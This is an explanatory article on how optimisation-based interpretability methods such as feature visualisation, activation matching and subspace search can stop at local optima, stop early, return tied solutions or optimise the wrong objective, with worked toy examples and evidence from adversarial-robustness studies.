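# Local optima and the choice of targets in optimisation-based interpretability

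## What these methods search for, and why the search is hard

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks work internally, and many of its methods rely on numerical optimisation. A researcher defines an objective, which is a function that scores candidates, and a computer adjusts a candidate step by step until its score stops improving. The candidate can be an image, a piece of text or a direction in the space of the network's internal states, and researchers treat the result as evidence about the network. For instance, they use an image that strongly activates one part of an image classifier as a picture of what that part detects. This interpretation assumes that the search found the best candidate or one that resembles it. Usually nothing guarantees this, because the search can stop at a candidate that scores almost as well as the best one but has quite different content.

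### Activations, units, directions and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectifier, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit, or neuron, is the element that computes one of these outputs; *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), uses the two words interchangeably. A unit's activation is the number it computes for a particular input. Training sets the weights, and the methods described here keep them fixed.

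The activations of a layer with n units form a vector a(x) in an n-dimensional activation space. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat single units as the axes of this space and combinations of units as other vectors in it. A direction is a vector d of length 1, and the activation along it is the inner product d·a(x), a weighted sum of the unit activations. Concepts need not line up with the axes. Olah and colleagues show one unit that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies, and they take such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to study. Work on language models therefore often uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a set of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Graham and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, consider latents more precise to study than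 single units because each latent ideally corresponds to a single concept.

The gradient of a function f at an input x, written ∇f(x), is the list of its slopes: one number for each entry of x, which gives the rate at which f rises when that entry rises a little. Gradient ascent repeats the step

x ← x + ε ∇f(x)

with a small step size ε. If x is an image and f the activation of a unit, each step nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises the activation. Text offers no such small nudges between one word and the next, so searches over text have to swap whole tokens (words or pieces of words).

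### Three families of search

Feature visualisation is the search for an input that strongly activates a chosen unit or direction:

maximise f(x) over all inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, set out the problem in this form. They fixed the input's length at ρ because a search could otherwise raise the activation just by making the input larger. A first-layer unit needs no search because its weighted sum is linear in x, so the best input is the unit's weight vector scaled to length ρ. Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent from random pixels, rescaling the image after each step. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, pursue the same goal in a language model, where x is a short prompt and f is the activation of a latent.

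Activation matching looks for an input whose internal activations equal a given vector t:

minimise ‖a(x) − t‖² over all inputs x

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, studied what information a layer keeps about an image. They recorded the layer's activation vector for a photograph, then searched from random noise for an image that reproduces the vector. They penalised unnatural-looking images because the layer may have discarded details that a viewer needs. Their follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), puts this family and feature visualisation into one framework. The vector t can be a code to match, as in the formula above, or a set of weights in the inner product t·a(x), which the search maximises. If t has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, maximising the inner product visualises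 one unit.

In subspace search the inputs stay fixed and the search varies the way of reading the activations. It minimises a loss L(θ) over a direction θ, or L(R) over a rotation R of activation space. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without any labels. They gave the network each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" attached and once with "No". A candidate direction turns the two activation vectors into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the statement is true, and the loss is the average over all questions of

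(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as those of a statement and its negation should. The second term rules out the trivial solution in which both probabilities are always one half.

The rotation version comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They start from a guess that the network carries out some simple algorithm with an intermediate variable, and look for the part of activation space that holds this variable. The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. The algorithm supplies the output that the base ought to produce if the variable took the value it has for the source. The search then tries candidate subspaces, copies the source's activations into the base's within each candidate, and compares the network's output with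 the algorithm's. If the k columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the copy is

a_new = a_base + QQᵀ(a_source − a_base)

and the loss measures how far the resulting output lies from the required one. Geiger and colleagues learned a rotation of the whole space and used its first few axes; *RAVEL* (2024), a later evaluation of such methods, saves computation by learning only the k vectors.

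The smallest example from Geiger and colleagues is a network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. The units' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If an experimenter copies the first unit's value from the second case into the first, the sum becomes 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The algorithm being tested would output "true", because both its variables are now true. If the experimenter instead rotates the axes back by 20 degrees before copying the first coordinate, the sum is 1.88 and the network correctly outputs "true". The search in this example has to find only one angle, but Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer, and a rotation in 768 dimensions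 has 294,528 free angles.

### Convexity and local optima

A minimisation problem is comparatively easy if its objective g is convex, which means that for any two candidates x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

g(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(y)

Between any two points, the graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line that joins them, so it cannot have two separate valleys with a ridge between them. If the set of permitted candidates is also convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, a search that only moves downhill cannot get stuck in a valley higher than the lowest one. The same holds for maximisation if the graph is turned upside down and the search moves uphill.

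Without convexity, a search may end at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves even though a better point exists further away. An optimum's basin is the set of starting points from which a search ends at that optimum. Basins depend on the search procedure as well as the objective. Olah and colleagues point out that using a different measure of distance between images can stretch or shrink the basins without moving any optimum. The optimality gap is the difference between the score a search reaches and the best possible score.

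A single rectifier can make the matching loss non-convex. Suppose a network has a single number x as input and max(0, x) as its activation, and the target t is 1. The matching loss is then (max(0, x) − 1)², which is 0 at x = 1 and 1 wherever x ≤ 0. At x = 0, halfway between −1 and 1, the loss is 1, which is above the average of 0.5 for those two points, so the function is not convex. The slope is zero for every negative x, so a gradient-based search that starts there never moves. A deep network combines many such pieces with positive and negative weights, and Mahendran and Vedaldi accordingly attribute the non-convexity of their objective to the network's function.

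Constraints have a similar effect. The midpoint between two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so the set of directions is not convex, and neither is the set of rotations. The loss of Burns and colleagues is non-convex for another reason too. Reversing a direction and its constant turns every probability p into 1 − p, which leaves the loss unchanged if p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one. The midpoint between a direction and its reverse is the zero vector, which assigns a probability of one half to everything and has a loss of 0.25. A good direction and its reverse are therefore two separate minima. This pair does no harm, since both describe the same line with "true" and "false" exchanged.

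A search can still succeed on some non-convex problems. *The Non-convex Geometry of Low-rank Matrix Optimization* (2016) covers a class of matrix problems in which every local minimum is global, so several simple procedures succeed from random starts. Phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that have lost their signs, is closer to activation matching because it amounts to inverting a one-layer network whose units take the absolute value, or the square, of a weighted sum. Its difficulty depends on the number of measurements. For the squared version, *A Sample Efficient Alternating Minimization-based Algorithm For Robust Phase Retrieval* (2024) cites a proof that all local minima are global once the number of measurements is on the order of d log³d, where d is the number of unknowns. *Reshaped Wirtinger Flow and Incremental Algorithm for Solving Quadratic System of Equations*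 (2016), which uses absolute values, reports that with fewer than about ten measurements per unknown, local minima exist and plain gradient descent from a random start often fails.

Occasionally a search can be rewritten so that it needs no starting point, though most searches in this field cannot. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found that the accuracy of Burns and colleagues' direction search varied with the random start on some datasets. They recast the search as an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves directly.

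### A unit with two patterns

A made-up unit shows how a good score and a wrong answer can go together. Let u and v be two perpendicular patterns of length 1, say a set of stripes and a curve. The input x also has length 1, and the unit computes

f(x) = max(u·x, 0.9 v·x)

It responds to whichever pattern is more prominent in the input, with a slight penalty for v. The best input is u, which scores 1.0.

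If the search starts at x = 0.8u + 0.6v, the two terms are 0.8 and 0.54. The first determines the activation, so the gradient is u, and each step (followed by rescaling to length 1) brings x closer to u. If the search starts at x = 0.6u + 0.8v, the terms are 0.6 and 0.72, so the gradient points along v and the search ends at v with an activation of 0.9. Any small change from v lowers the activation, and a path from v to u has to drop to about 0.67 before it can climb to 1.0. Gradient ascent only moves uphill, so it stays at v.

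The boundary between the basins is the set of inputs for which u·x = 0.9 v·x. It cuts the sphere of permitted inputs exactly in half, so searches from uniformly random starts end at u half the time and at v half the time. The split is the same for any positive factor in place of 0.9, so searches can reach a much worse optimum as often as the best one. With a factor of 0.3, half of all searches would still end at v, where the score would be 0.3.

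With the factor at 0.9, v is near-optimal, with an optimality gap of 0.1 that many experimenters would accept. Yet v is orthogonal to u. Someone who ran one search and got v would report that the unit is a curve detector. The unit does respond to curves, but it responds more strongly to stripes, which the report would miss.

The usual precaution is to restart the search from another starting point or random seed. *A General System for Heuristic Solution of Convex Problems over Nonconvex Sets* (2016) recommends restarts as a general way to improve the odds of finding a better solution. Erhan and colleagues used nine random starts per unit, Burns and colleagues ran their search ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, and Geiger and colleagues reported the best of three runs. On the toy unit, three runs all miss u one time in eight, and ten runs all miss it about one time in a thousand.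 Restarts can be less reliable in a real network, where basins need not be equal in size. If only one start in a hundred fell in u's basin, ten runs would all miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and would then all return the same wrong answer.

When restarts disagree, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging works poorly for the toy unit because the mean of u and v, rescaled to length 1, scores only 0.71, less than either, and mixes two patterns that each activate the unit on their own. Keeping only the highest result recovers u but hides v. Showing both is the most informative option here, provided that the restarts have found both.

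### Targets and how experimenters pick them

The target is what an experimenter sets the search to reach. In feature visualisation it is a unit, a direction or a latent, whose activation the search usually maximises. Olah and colleagues also list other targets, including a whole layer and the score of an output class. An experimenter could also aim for a moderate activation level, which may require quite a different input from the maximum. In activation matching the target is the vector t. In the search of Geiger and colleagues, it is a required change in output, which the algorithm supplies for each pair of inputs. Burns and colleagues, who have no correct outputs to aim at, instead target a relation that the two probabilities must satisfy.

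The choice of target also determines whether we can measure the optimality gap. Mahendran and Vedaldi took t from an actual photograph, which makes it a planted target. At least one input reproduces it exactly, so the lowest possible squared distance is zero and any remaining distance is the gap. (The penalty on unnatural images complicates this, since the original photograph need not minimise the sum of distance and penalty.) A made-up vector t may correspond to no input at all, so a large remaining distance could mean either a failed search or an unreachable target. In feature visualisation, the highest possible activation is normally unknown. Cardoso and colleagues therefore divide each optimised prompt's activation by the strongest activation found in a text dataset. If the ratio is below 1, the search missed a better input, but if it is above 1, we still don't know how far the prompt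 is from the true maximum.

Target sampling is the rule for choosing which targets to search on, and it can change a reported success rate as much as the search method does. If one unit in ten in a layer resembled the two-pattern toy unit and the rest had a single optimum, single searches would miss the best pattern 5 per cent of the time on units drawn evenly from the layer, but half the time on the two-pattern units alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the first 100 validation images of a standard image collection for one of their tests. Cardoso and colleagues sorted latents from six layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B into a grid by how often each latent fires, how narrowly it fires within a text and how varied its triggering tokens are. They then drew 486 latents from across the grid. For some follow-up experiments, they drew 50 latents from the last three layers and deliberately favoured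 those on which an earlier search method had done badly.

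## How a search misleads, and how that distorts a conclusion

A search can mislead a researcher in four ways, each with its own test. It can end at a local optimum, stop while its score is still rising, return one of many solutions that score equally well, or find the true optimum of an objective that does not measure what the researcher intended. A better search would avoid a local optimum or an early stop, but it could not choose between tied solutions or correct the objective.

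| What went wrong | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The search ended at a local optimum | Restart it elsewhere and see whether the final scores differ |
| The search stopped too early | Run it for longer and see whether the score keeps rising |
| Many solutions have equal scores | Compare the content of solutions that score the same |
| The objective has the wrong optimum | Score an answer known to be right and compare it with the search's result |

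Much of the evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attack searches for the alteration, usually by gradient ascent on the classifier's error with the weights fixed, so it closely resembles feature visualisation. Researchers in that field have studied failed searches carefully because they often judge a network to be robust when attacks on it fail.

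### Local optima in piecewise-linear networks

A network built from rectifiers is piecewise linear. Each unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region of input space, within which the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the gradient is constant. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) traces the failures of gradient search to this structure. The gradient applies only within the region that contains the current input, and even a small step can cross into a region with a different gradient.

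Three rectifiers are enough for an illustration. Let x lie between 0 and 4, and let

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + 3 max(0, x − 2)

The score has a slope of 1 up to x = 1, −1 from there to x = 2, and 2 from there to x = 4. It has a local optimum of 1 at x = 1, but its highest value is 4, at x = 4. Gradient ascent from x = 0.55 with a step size of 0.1 climbs to 0.95, steps over the peak to 1.05, steps back to 0.95 and alternates between the two forever. With this step size, searches fail in the same way from practically every start below x = 2, and these starts make up half of the permitted range.

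Larger steps sometimes help. With a step size of 1.2, a search from 0.9 lands at 2.1, beyond the valley, and goes on to x = 4. But a search from 0.7 lands at 1.9, where the slope is negative, so the next step returns it to 0.7. Yu and Gao likewise warn that larger steps are not a robust solution.

The slope in this example does not become small near the local optimum, though on a smooth hill it would. For this reason, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* that the size of the gradient is an unreliable sign of a local optimum in a rectifier network. Their search instead monitors improvements in the output, and when these become small, it continues from a randomly perturbed copy of the best input so far. In two-hour runs on 720 networks with random weights, it generally reached higher outputs than plain gradient ascent. They infer that the advantage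 arises late in a run, when plain ascent is caught in a local optimum and the perturbed search escapes. The comparison is only between the two methods, so it does not show how far either was from the true maximum.

For a small network, a solver can find the global maximum of a unit's activation. Representing each unit's state by a variable that must be 0 or 1 turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, and the solver rules out combinations of states until it has proved that no better input exists. *ReLU activated Multi-Layer Neural Networks trained with Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2020) mentions an earlier proposal to use such programs to find the inputs that maximise a unit's activation, which would be feature visualisation with a guaranteed answer. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the method soon becomes too slow as networks grow.

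In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a related solver to measure the optimality gap of a gradient attack on a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. The attack looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network report a chosen wrong digit, and the solver then searched for the true minimum. When they measured a change by how much it altered the most affected pixel, the true minimum was on average about 12 per cent below the attack's result in the cases the solver completed. In many cases the difference was 30 or 40 per cent.

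Carlini and colleagues also tried to improve the attack by taking random steps away from the original image before the descent, but this did not help significantly. When they took a small step towards the true optimum, the attack converged to it. A better basin was therefore close by, but random starts seldom landed in it. So even when restarts all reach the same score, they may have missed a better basin. If their scores differ, some of them must have stopped short of the best one.

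### Searches that stop too early

The function f above also illustrates the effect of stopping a search too early. A search from x = 2.1 with a step size of 0.1 moves 0.2 to the right at each step and needs ten steps to reach x = 4. If the researcher stops it after three steps, it is at x = 2.7, with a score of 1.4 instead of 4. A longer run would fix this, but it would not help the search that started at 0.55.

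Both problems can occur in one experiment. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined logit squeezing, a training method that keeps a network's output scores small and that its proposers recommended as a defence. On handwritten digits, the network's accuracy was 70.6 per cent under a standard attack with 40 small steps from a single start, and 39.0 per cent under an attack with 200 larger steps. Because the number and size of the steps both changed, the drop cannot be attributed to run length alone, but it means that many of the first attack's failures came from poor settings. Running the stronger attack from 10,000 starting points per image reduced accuracy to 5.0 per cent.

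*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists two checks that would catch such cases. More iterations should raise an attack's success rate, and an attack that uses gradients should do better than one that does not.

Running a search for longer helps little where the gradient is almost zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a gradient of about 2.07 where attacks on one network succeeded and 0.03 where they failed. A one-step attack using gradients from a separately trained network reduced accuracy to 13.22 per cent, compared with 14.04 per cent using the attacked network's own gradients. The difference is small, but one would expect the borrowed gradients to do worse. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) classes uninformative gradients as a problem of the loss function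 and the network, which a better implementation of the attack does not fix.

### Different solutions with equal scores

Suppose the two-pattern unit from the previous section computed max(u·x, v·x), without the factor of 0.9. Stripes and curves would then both score 1.0, and a search that returned either would have found a global optimum. Someone who looked only at that result's score could not tell that the unit responds just as strongly to the other pattern.

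In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for ties of this kind in explanations of whole networks. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to list and test every candidate explanation, so a faulty search could not affect the result. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right output on their own, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then worked out which logic gates each circuit's units could be computing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

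They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to activations, as Geiger and colleagues do. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings that passed every swap test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. These explanations contradict each other about what the network computes or where it computes it.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, which suggests that networks that perform more tasks have fewer rival explanations. Larger networks might therefore be less ambiguous, but the one example they tested gives this idea little support. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network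 that told handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments either.

Whether ties matter depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, are an example. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on five traits and found that vectors pointing in quite different directions had the same effect on behaviour. The vectors could still be used to control the models, but their effect on behaviour could not establish that any one of them was the model's representation of a trait.

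When many explanations fit equally well, the search procedure also influences which one researchers find, and readers may not notice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that different datasets, optimisation procedures and settings lead to different explanations in such cases. Two teams could then both report a perfect score and disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct.

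### Objectives with the wrong optimum

In one case from machine translation, a weak search concealed a bad objective. The systems in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) assign a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. There are too many to list, so the usual procedure is beam search, which extends a few promising translations word by word. The paper introduced a slower method that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, and showed that beam search missed it for more than half of the sentences. But the most probable translation was often empty, so beam search gave usable translations partly because it missed the optimum.

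The same objective can be sound for another task. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied systems that inflect single words, for example by turning "walk" into "walked". The empty string was almost never the most probable output, and greedy search, which takes the most likely continuation at each step, often found the global optimum. Researchers therefore have to test an objective on the task they are studying.

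Researchers can tell whether the search or the objective is at fault if they have a case with a known answer. Suppose the right answer scores 8. If the search returns something that scores 6, the search is at fault, because a better-scoring candidate existed. If it returns a wrong answer that scores 9, the objective is at fault, and a stronger search will only find more answers of that kind. Both faults can be present at once. A search that stops at 6 misses the wrong answer at 9, much as beam search missed the empty translation, so researchers should repeat the test after improving the search. Planted targets, which a later section discusses, provide known answers for activation matching.

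### What success and failure prove

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any prompt can raise the activation of a latent above 5. If a search returns a prompt that scores 6, the argument is short:

1. This prompt produces an activation of 6.
2. Therefore some prompt produces an activation above 5.

The quality of the search makes no difference here, because anyone can check the premise by running the network once on the prompt. If the best prompt that the search finds scores only 4, the researcher needs a longer argument to conclude that the answer is no:

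1. The search found no prompt above 5.
2. If such a prompt existed, the search would have found it.
3. Therefore no such prompt exists.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is a claim about the search, and the search's failure is not evidence for that claim. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as an exact solver or the search's record of success on similar problems with known answers.

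How strongly a failed search suggests that no suitable prompt exists depends on how reliably the search finds such prompts when they do exist. Suppose, for illustration, that before the search the researcher puts the probability that one exists at 50 per cent. If the search finds existing prompts 95 per cent of the time, a failure lowers that probability to about 5 per cent. If it finds them 60 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 29 per cent, and if it finds them 10 per cent of the time, to 47 per cent.

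The highest activation a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Similarly, Mosbach and colleagues point out that a network's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst possible attack, and that accuracy may be far lower.

### False claims of absence

A layer might have 100 latents, each of which some prompt can push above a chosen threshold. If a search finds such prompts for only 60 of them, a researcher who trusts the search will wrongly report that the other 40 do not respond to anything.

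Mosbach and colleagues documented an error of this kind on a larger scale when they tested their networks on 1,000 images. The standard attack found no adversarial example within the permitted size of change for about 700 images, but the strongest attack failed on only about 50. The standard attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for about 650 images. These results don't establish whether the last 50 are safe or merely harder to attack.

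### False differences between layers or models

Suppose the true maximum activation is 10 in each of two layers, and a search reaches 9.5 in the first and 7 in the second. A researcher would report that the second layer responds 26 per cent less strongly, though the difference comes entirely from the optimality gaps of 0.5 and 3. Using identical settings in both layers doesn't make the comparison fair, because they can suit one layer and not the other. In language models, a search can fail more often in some layers than in others (see the section on feature visualisation in language models).

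In Yu and Gao's results, adversarial training made a network more robust, but searching with a standard gradient attack exaggerated the improvement. They compared a network trained in the ordinary way with one that also had adversarial examples in its training data. The standard attack succeeded 96.78 per cent of the time on the ordinary network and 4.92 per cent of the time on the adversarially trained one. They ran this attack until it converged, so it is unlikely to have failed because it stopped too early. Their own method, which also takes account of how units might switch on or off, did about as well as the standard attack on the ordinary network but succeeded 27.93 per cent of the time on the adversarially trained one.

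An inadequate search can also hide a real difference. Under the standard attack of Mosbach and colleagues, the network with logit squeezing kept 70.6 per cent accuracy and an adversarially trained network kept 95.2 per cent, so both defences appeared to work. The strongest attack reduced these figures to 5.0 and 88.0 per cent.

A poor search can still give an accurate comparison if the gaps are similar. Carlini and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 35 cases, out of 90, that their solver completed for both. The average gap was 12.3 per cent for the ordinary network and 11.2 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The attack's results implied that the adversarially trained network required changes about 4.3 times as large, close to the true ratio of about 4.2. This is reassuring for that pair of networks, but the cases a solver can complete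 may not be typical.

### False uniqueness and the number of restarts

The claim that a unit has only one pattern is also a claim of absence. Ten restarts that all return the same pattern do not prove it, because all ten starts may lie in one basin. If a unit had two equally good patterns, and the basin of one caught 90 per cent of starts, all ten restarts would return that pattern about 35 per cent of the time.

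The chance of missing a basin follows from its size. If the basin catches a fraction p of starts and the starts are independent, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below δ, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 28.4, so 29 runs are needed. With the same δ, 5 runs are enough if half of all starts lead to the basin, but 299 are needed if 1 per cent do.

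In practice p is unknown, so it is more useful to estimate how large a basin could be if none of n runs has reached it. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The following values illustrate the formula and do not come from any particular network.

| Runs that never reached the basin | Largest share of starts it could still catch |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
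| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

The three runs of Geiger and colleagues and the ten of Burns and colleagues belong near the top of this table. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for text that reproduces a target set of activations, found that results varied between runs, and repeated part of the experiment with five random seeds. Five seeds can give a rough idea of how much a success rate varies, which was their purpose. They would be weak evidence that no other kind of solution exists, because all five runs could miss a basin that captures as many as 45 per cent of starts.

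Some basins are so small that even a very long series of restarts can miss them. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 restarts for single images and found cases in which only a good starting point led to an adversarial example. The arithmetic also depends on every run drawing its start from the same distribution, because p is the share of that distribution that lies in the basin. If random noise almost never falls in a basin, starting the search somewhere else may work better than adding more random starts.

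## Feature visualisation in image models

Feature visualisation began with image models, and most of the evidence on how its searches fail comes from them. An image optimised for activation alone usually looks like noise, so researchers have added steps that make the result easier to read. Some change the route of the search and others change the objective, so a clear picture may reflect the procedure as much as the network. Most results from before 2025 concern convolutional networks of the 2010s, which slide small filters across an image. These results are now dated, and researchers have published much less about restarts on the larger transformer models that followed.

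### The procedure step by step

The search starts from random noise. Noise shows no recognisable object, so it has no obvious bias towards any particular result, but every noise image still lies in the basin of attraction of some local optimum.

The next step is gradient ascent on the pixels. When Nguyen and colleagues stopped there, their search for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, produced an image that the network labelled a bell pepper but no person would recognise. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar fine-grained patterns when the target is a direction rather than a unit, and compares them to adversarial examples. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip pixels or pool neighbouring ones. These layers create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each step of the ascent adds some of it to the image.

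The third step is to search in frequency space. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The search adjusts a list z of wave strengths, and a matrix W turns this list into an image, x = Wz. Plain gradient ascent on z then changes the image by

x ← x + ε W Wᵀ ∇f(x)

If W is invertible, this update is zero only where ∇f(x) is zero, so W doesn't move the optima. But W gives broad waves more weight than fine ones, as natural photographs do, and this changes the direction of the search. Suppose the gradient at the start is 1 for a broad wave and 2 for a fine one. With equal weights, the search moves mostly towards fine texture. If the fine wave has a weight of 0.1, its part of the step is multiplied by 0.1², which reduces it to 0.02, and the search moves almost entirely towards the broad shape.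 If there is an optimum in each direction, the two searches can end at different ones.

It is hard to tell whether this happens in practice or whether the new coordinates merely speed up the search. *Feature Visualization* mentions evidence for both. Searches kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they had not converged. But with all other aids switched off, the frequency version seemed to produce less high-frequency noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) started its searches from photographs and found that the frequency version changed them in visible, meaningful ways, while a search over pixels did not.

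The fourth step is to jitter the image by shifting, rotating and rescaling it at random before each update. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels followed by shifts of up to 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5 per cent. The search now maximises the average of f(T(x)) over random transformations T, which is a new objective with its own optima. For example, a one-pixel checkerboard might score 1.0 in the right position and 0 when shifted by one pixel, while a broad curve scores 0.8 in both positions. The checkerboard scores higher under the original objective, but it averages 0.5 over the two positions, so the curve scores higher under the new one.

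The last step is to subtract a regularisation penalty R(x) from the activation. A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it also moves the optimum and suppresses real edges along with the noise. *SALVE* (2025) applies much the same method to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, starting from noise and using random transformations and a total-variation penalty.

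Some methods restrict images more strictly. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), or MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes each wave's strength at a value typical of photographs, and optimises only the waves' positions. Other methods search over the input code of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images, so the search cannot reach optima that the generator cannot produce.

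Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, measured how much a generator can affect the search for images that excite a unit. Their method, XDream, replaces gradients with a genetic algorithm, which evolves generator codes over 500 generations of 20 images each and keeps those that excite the unit most. When the algorithm evolved raw pixels instead, it did poorly in most of the layers they tested but matched the generators in an early layer. The choice between generator codes and pixels therefore mattered mainly for units that respond to complicated features. However, realistic details in the resulting images may come from the generator rather than the network under study.

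### What restarts have shown

Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that searches that start from different random images often converge to similar results. Xiao and Kreiman found in the same year that, across ten random starts, the standard deviation of the final activation was less than 10 per cent of its value. The images differed pixel by pixel but had the same colours and shapes.

Xiao and Kreiman then tried starting points that should be better or worse than random ones. For each unit, they took the 20 photographs with the highest, middling and lowest activations in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and converted them into generator codes. The choice made no difference in an early layer. In higher layers, searches from better photographs ended at somewhat higher activations, so some of the other searches had stopped below the highest activation available. Xiao and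 Kreiman doubt that local optima were the cause, because searches from poor starts improved at least as much as those from good ones. This is weak evidence, since a search from a poor start has more room to improve. Longer runs would have helped to show whether the searches had reached local optima or had ended too early.

By contrast, repeated searches gave visibly different images in a later test by Carloni (2025), reported in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*. He ran six searches for each of several classes of a pretrained image classifier, starting all six from the same noise image with the same settings and a fixed random seed. He regards the variation as useful because it reveals more of what a unit responds to. But he compared the images only by eye, so it is unknown how far their scores differed or whether they lay in separate basins.

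These findings can all be true, because Xiao and Kreiman's figure of 10 per cent is for activations, and two images can have nearly equal activations but look different. Their generator also confined every search to the same family of natural-looking images, which would make the results more alike, whereas Carloni used no generator. Carloni's result also shows that fixing the starting point and seed does not guarantee the same image each time.

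### Choosing among restarts by eye

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a much newer system that predicts how a person's brain responds to video, sound and text. For video, TRIBE v2 uses the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a large transformer, to predict brain-scan signals at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They looked for still images that would excite each of seven visual regions by maximising the predicted activity in the region minus the average elsewhere, with a small penalty on wave strength. Limited computing resources kept them to five restarts of 3,000 steps for each region, and five runs can easily miss a large basin.

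One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Bladon and Bent saw facial features in every result for this region, though in different arrangements. The image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like. They conclude that activation is a poor guide to how readable an image is, and advise researchers to choose a representative image by inspecting the results of all the restarts.

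This advice lets the researcher's expectations influence the result. Neuroscientists already know that the region responds to faces, so someone who picks the most face-like image will tend to confirm this whatever the model has learned. Suppose one restart in ten looks vaguely like a face by accident. The chance of getting at least one such image is 41 per cent with five restarts and 88 per cent with twenty. More restarts reduce the risk of missing a basin, but they also make this kind of selection more misleading.

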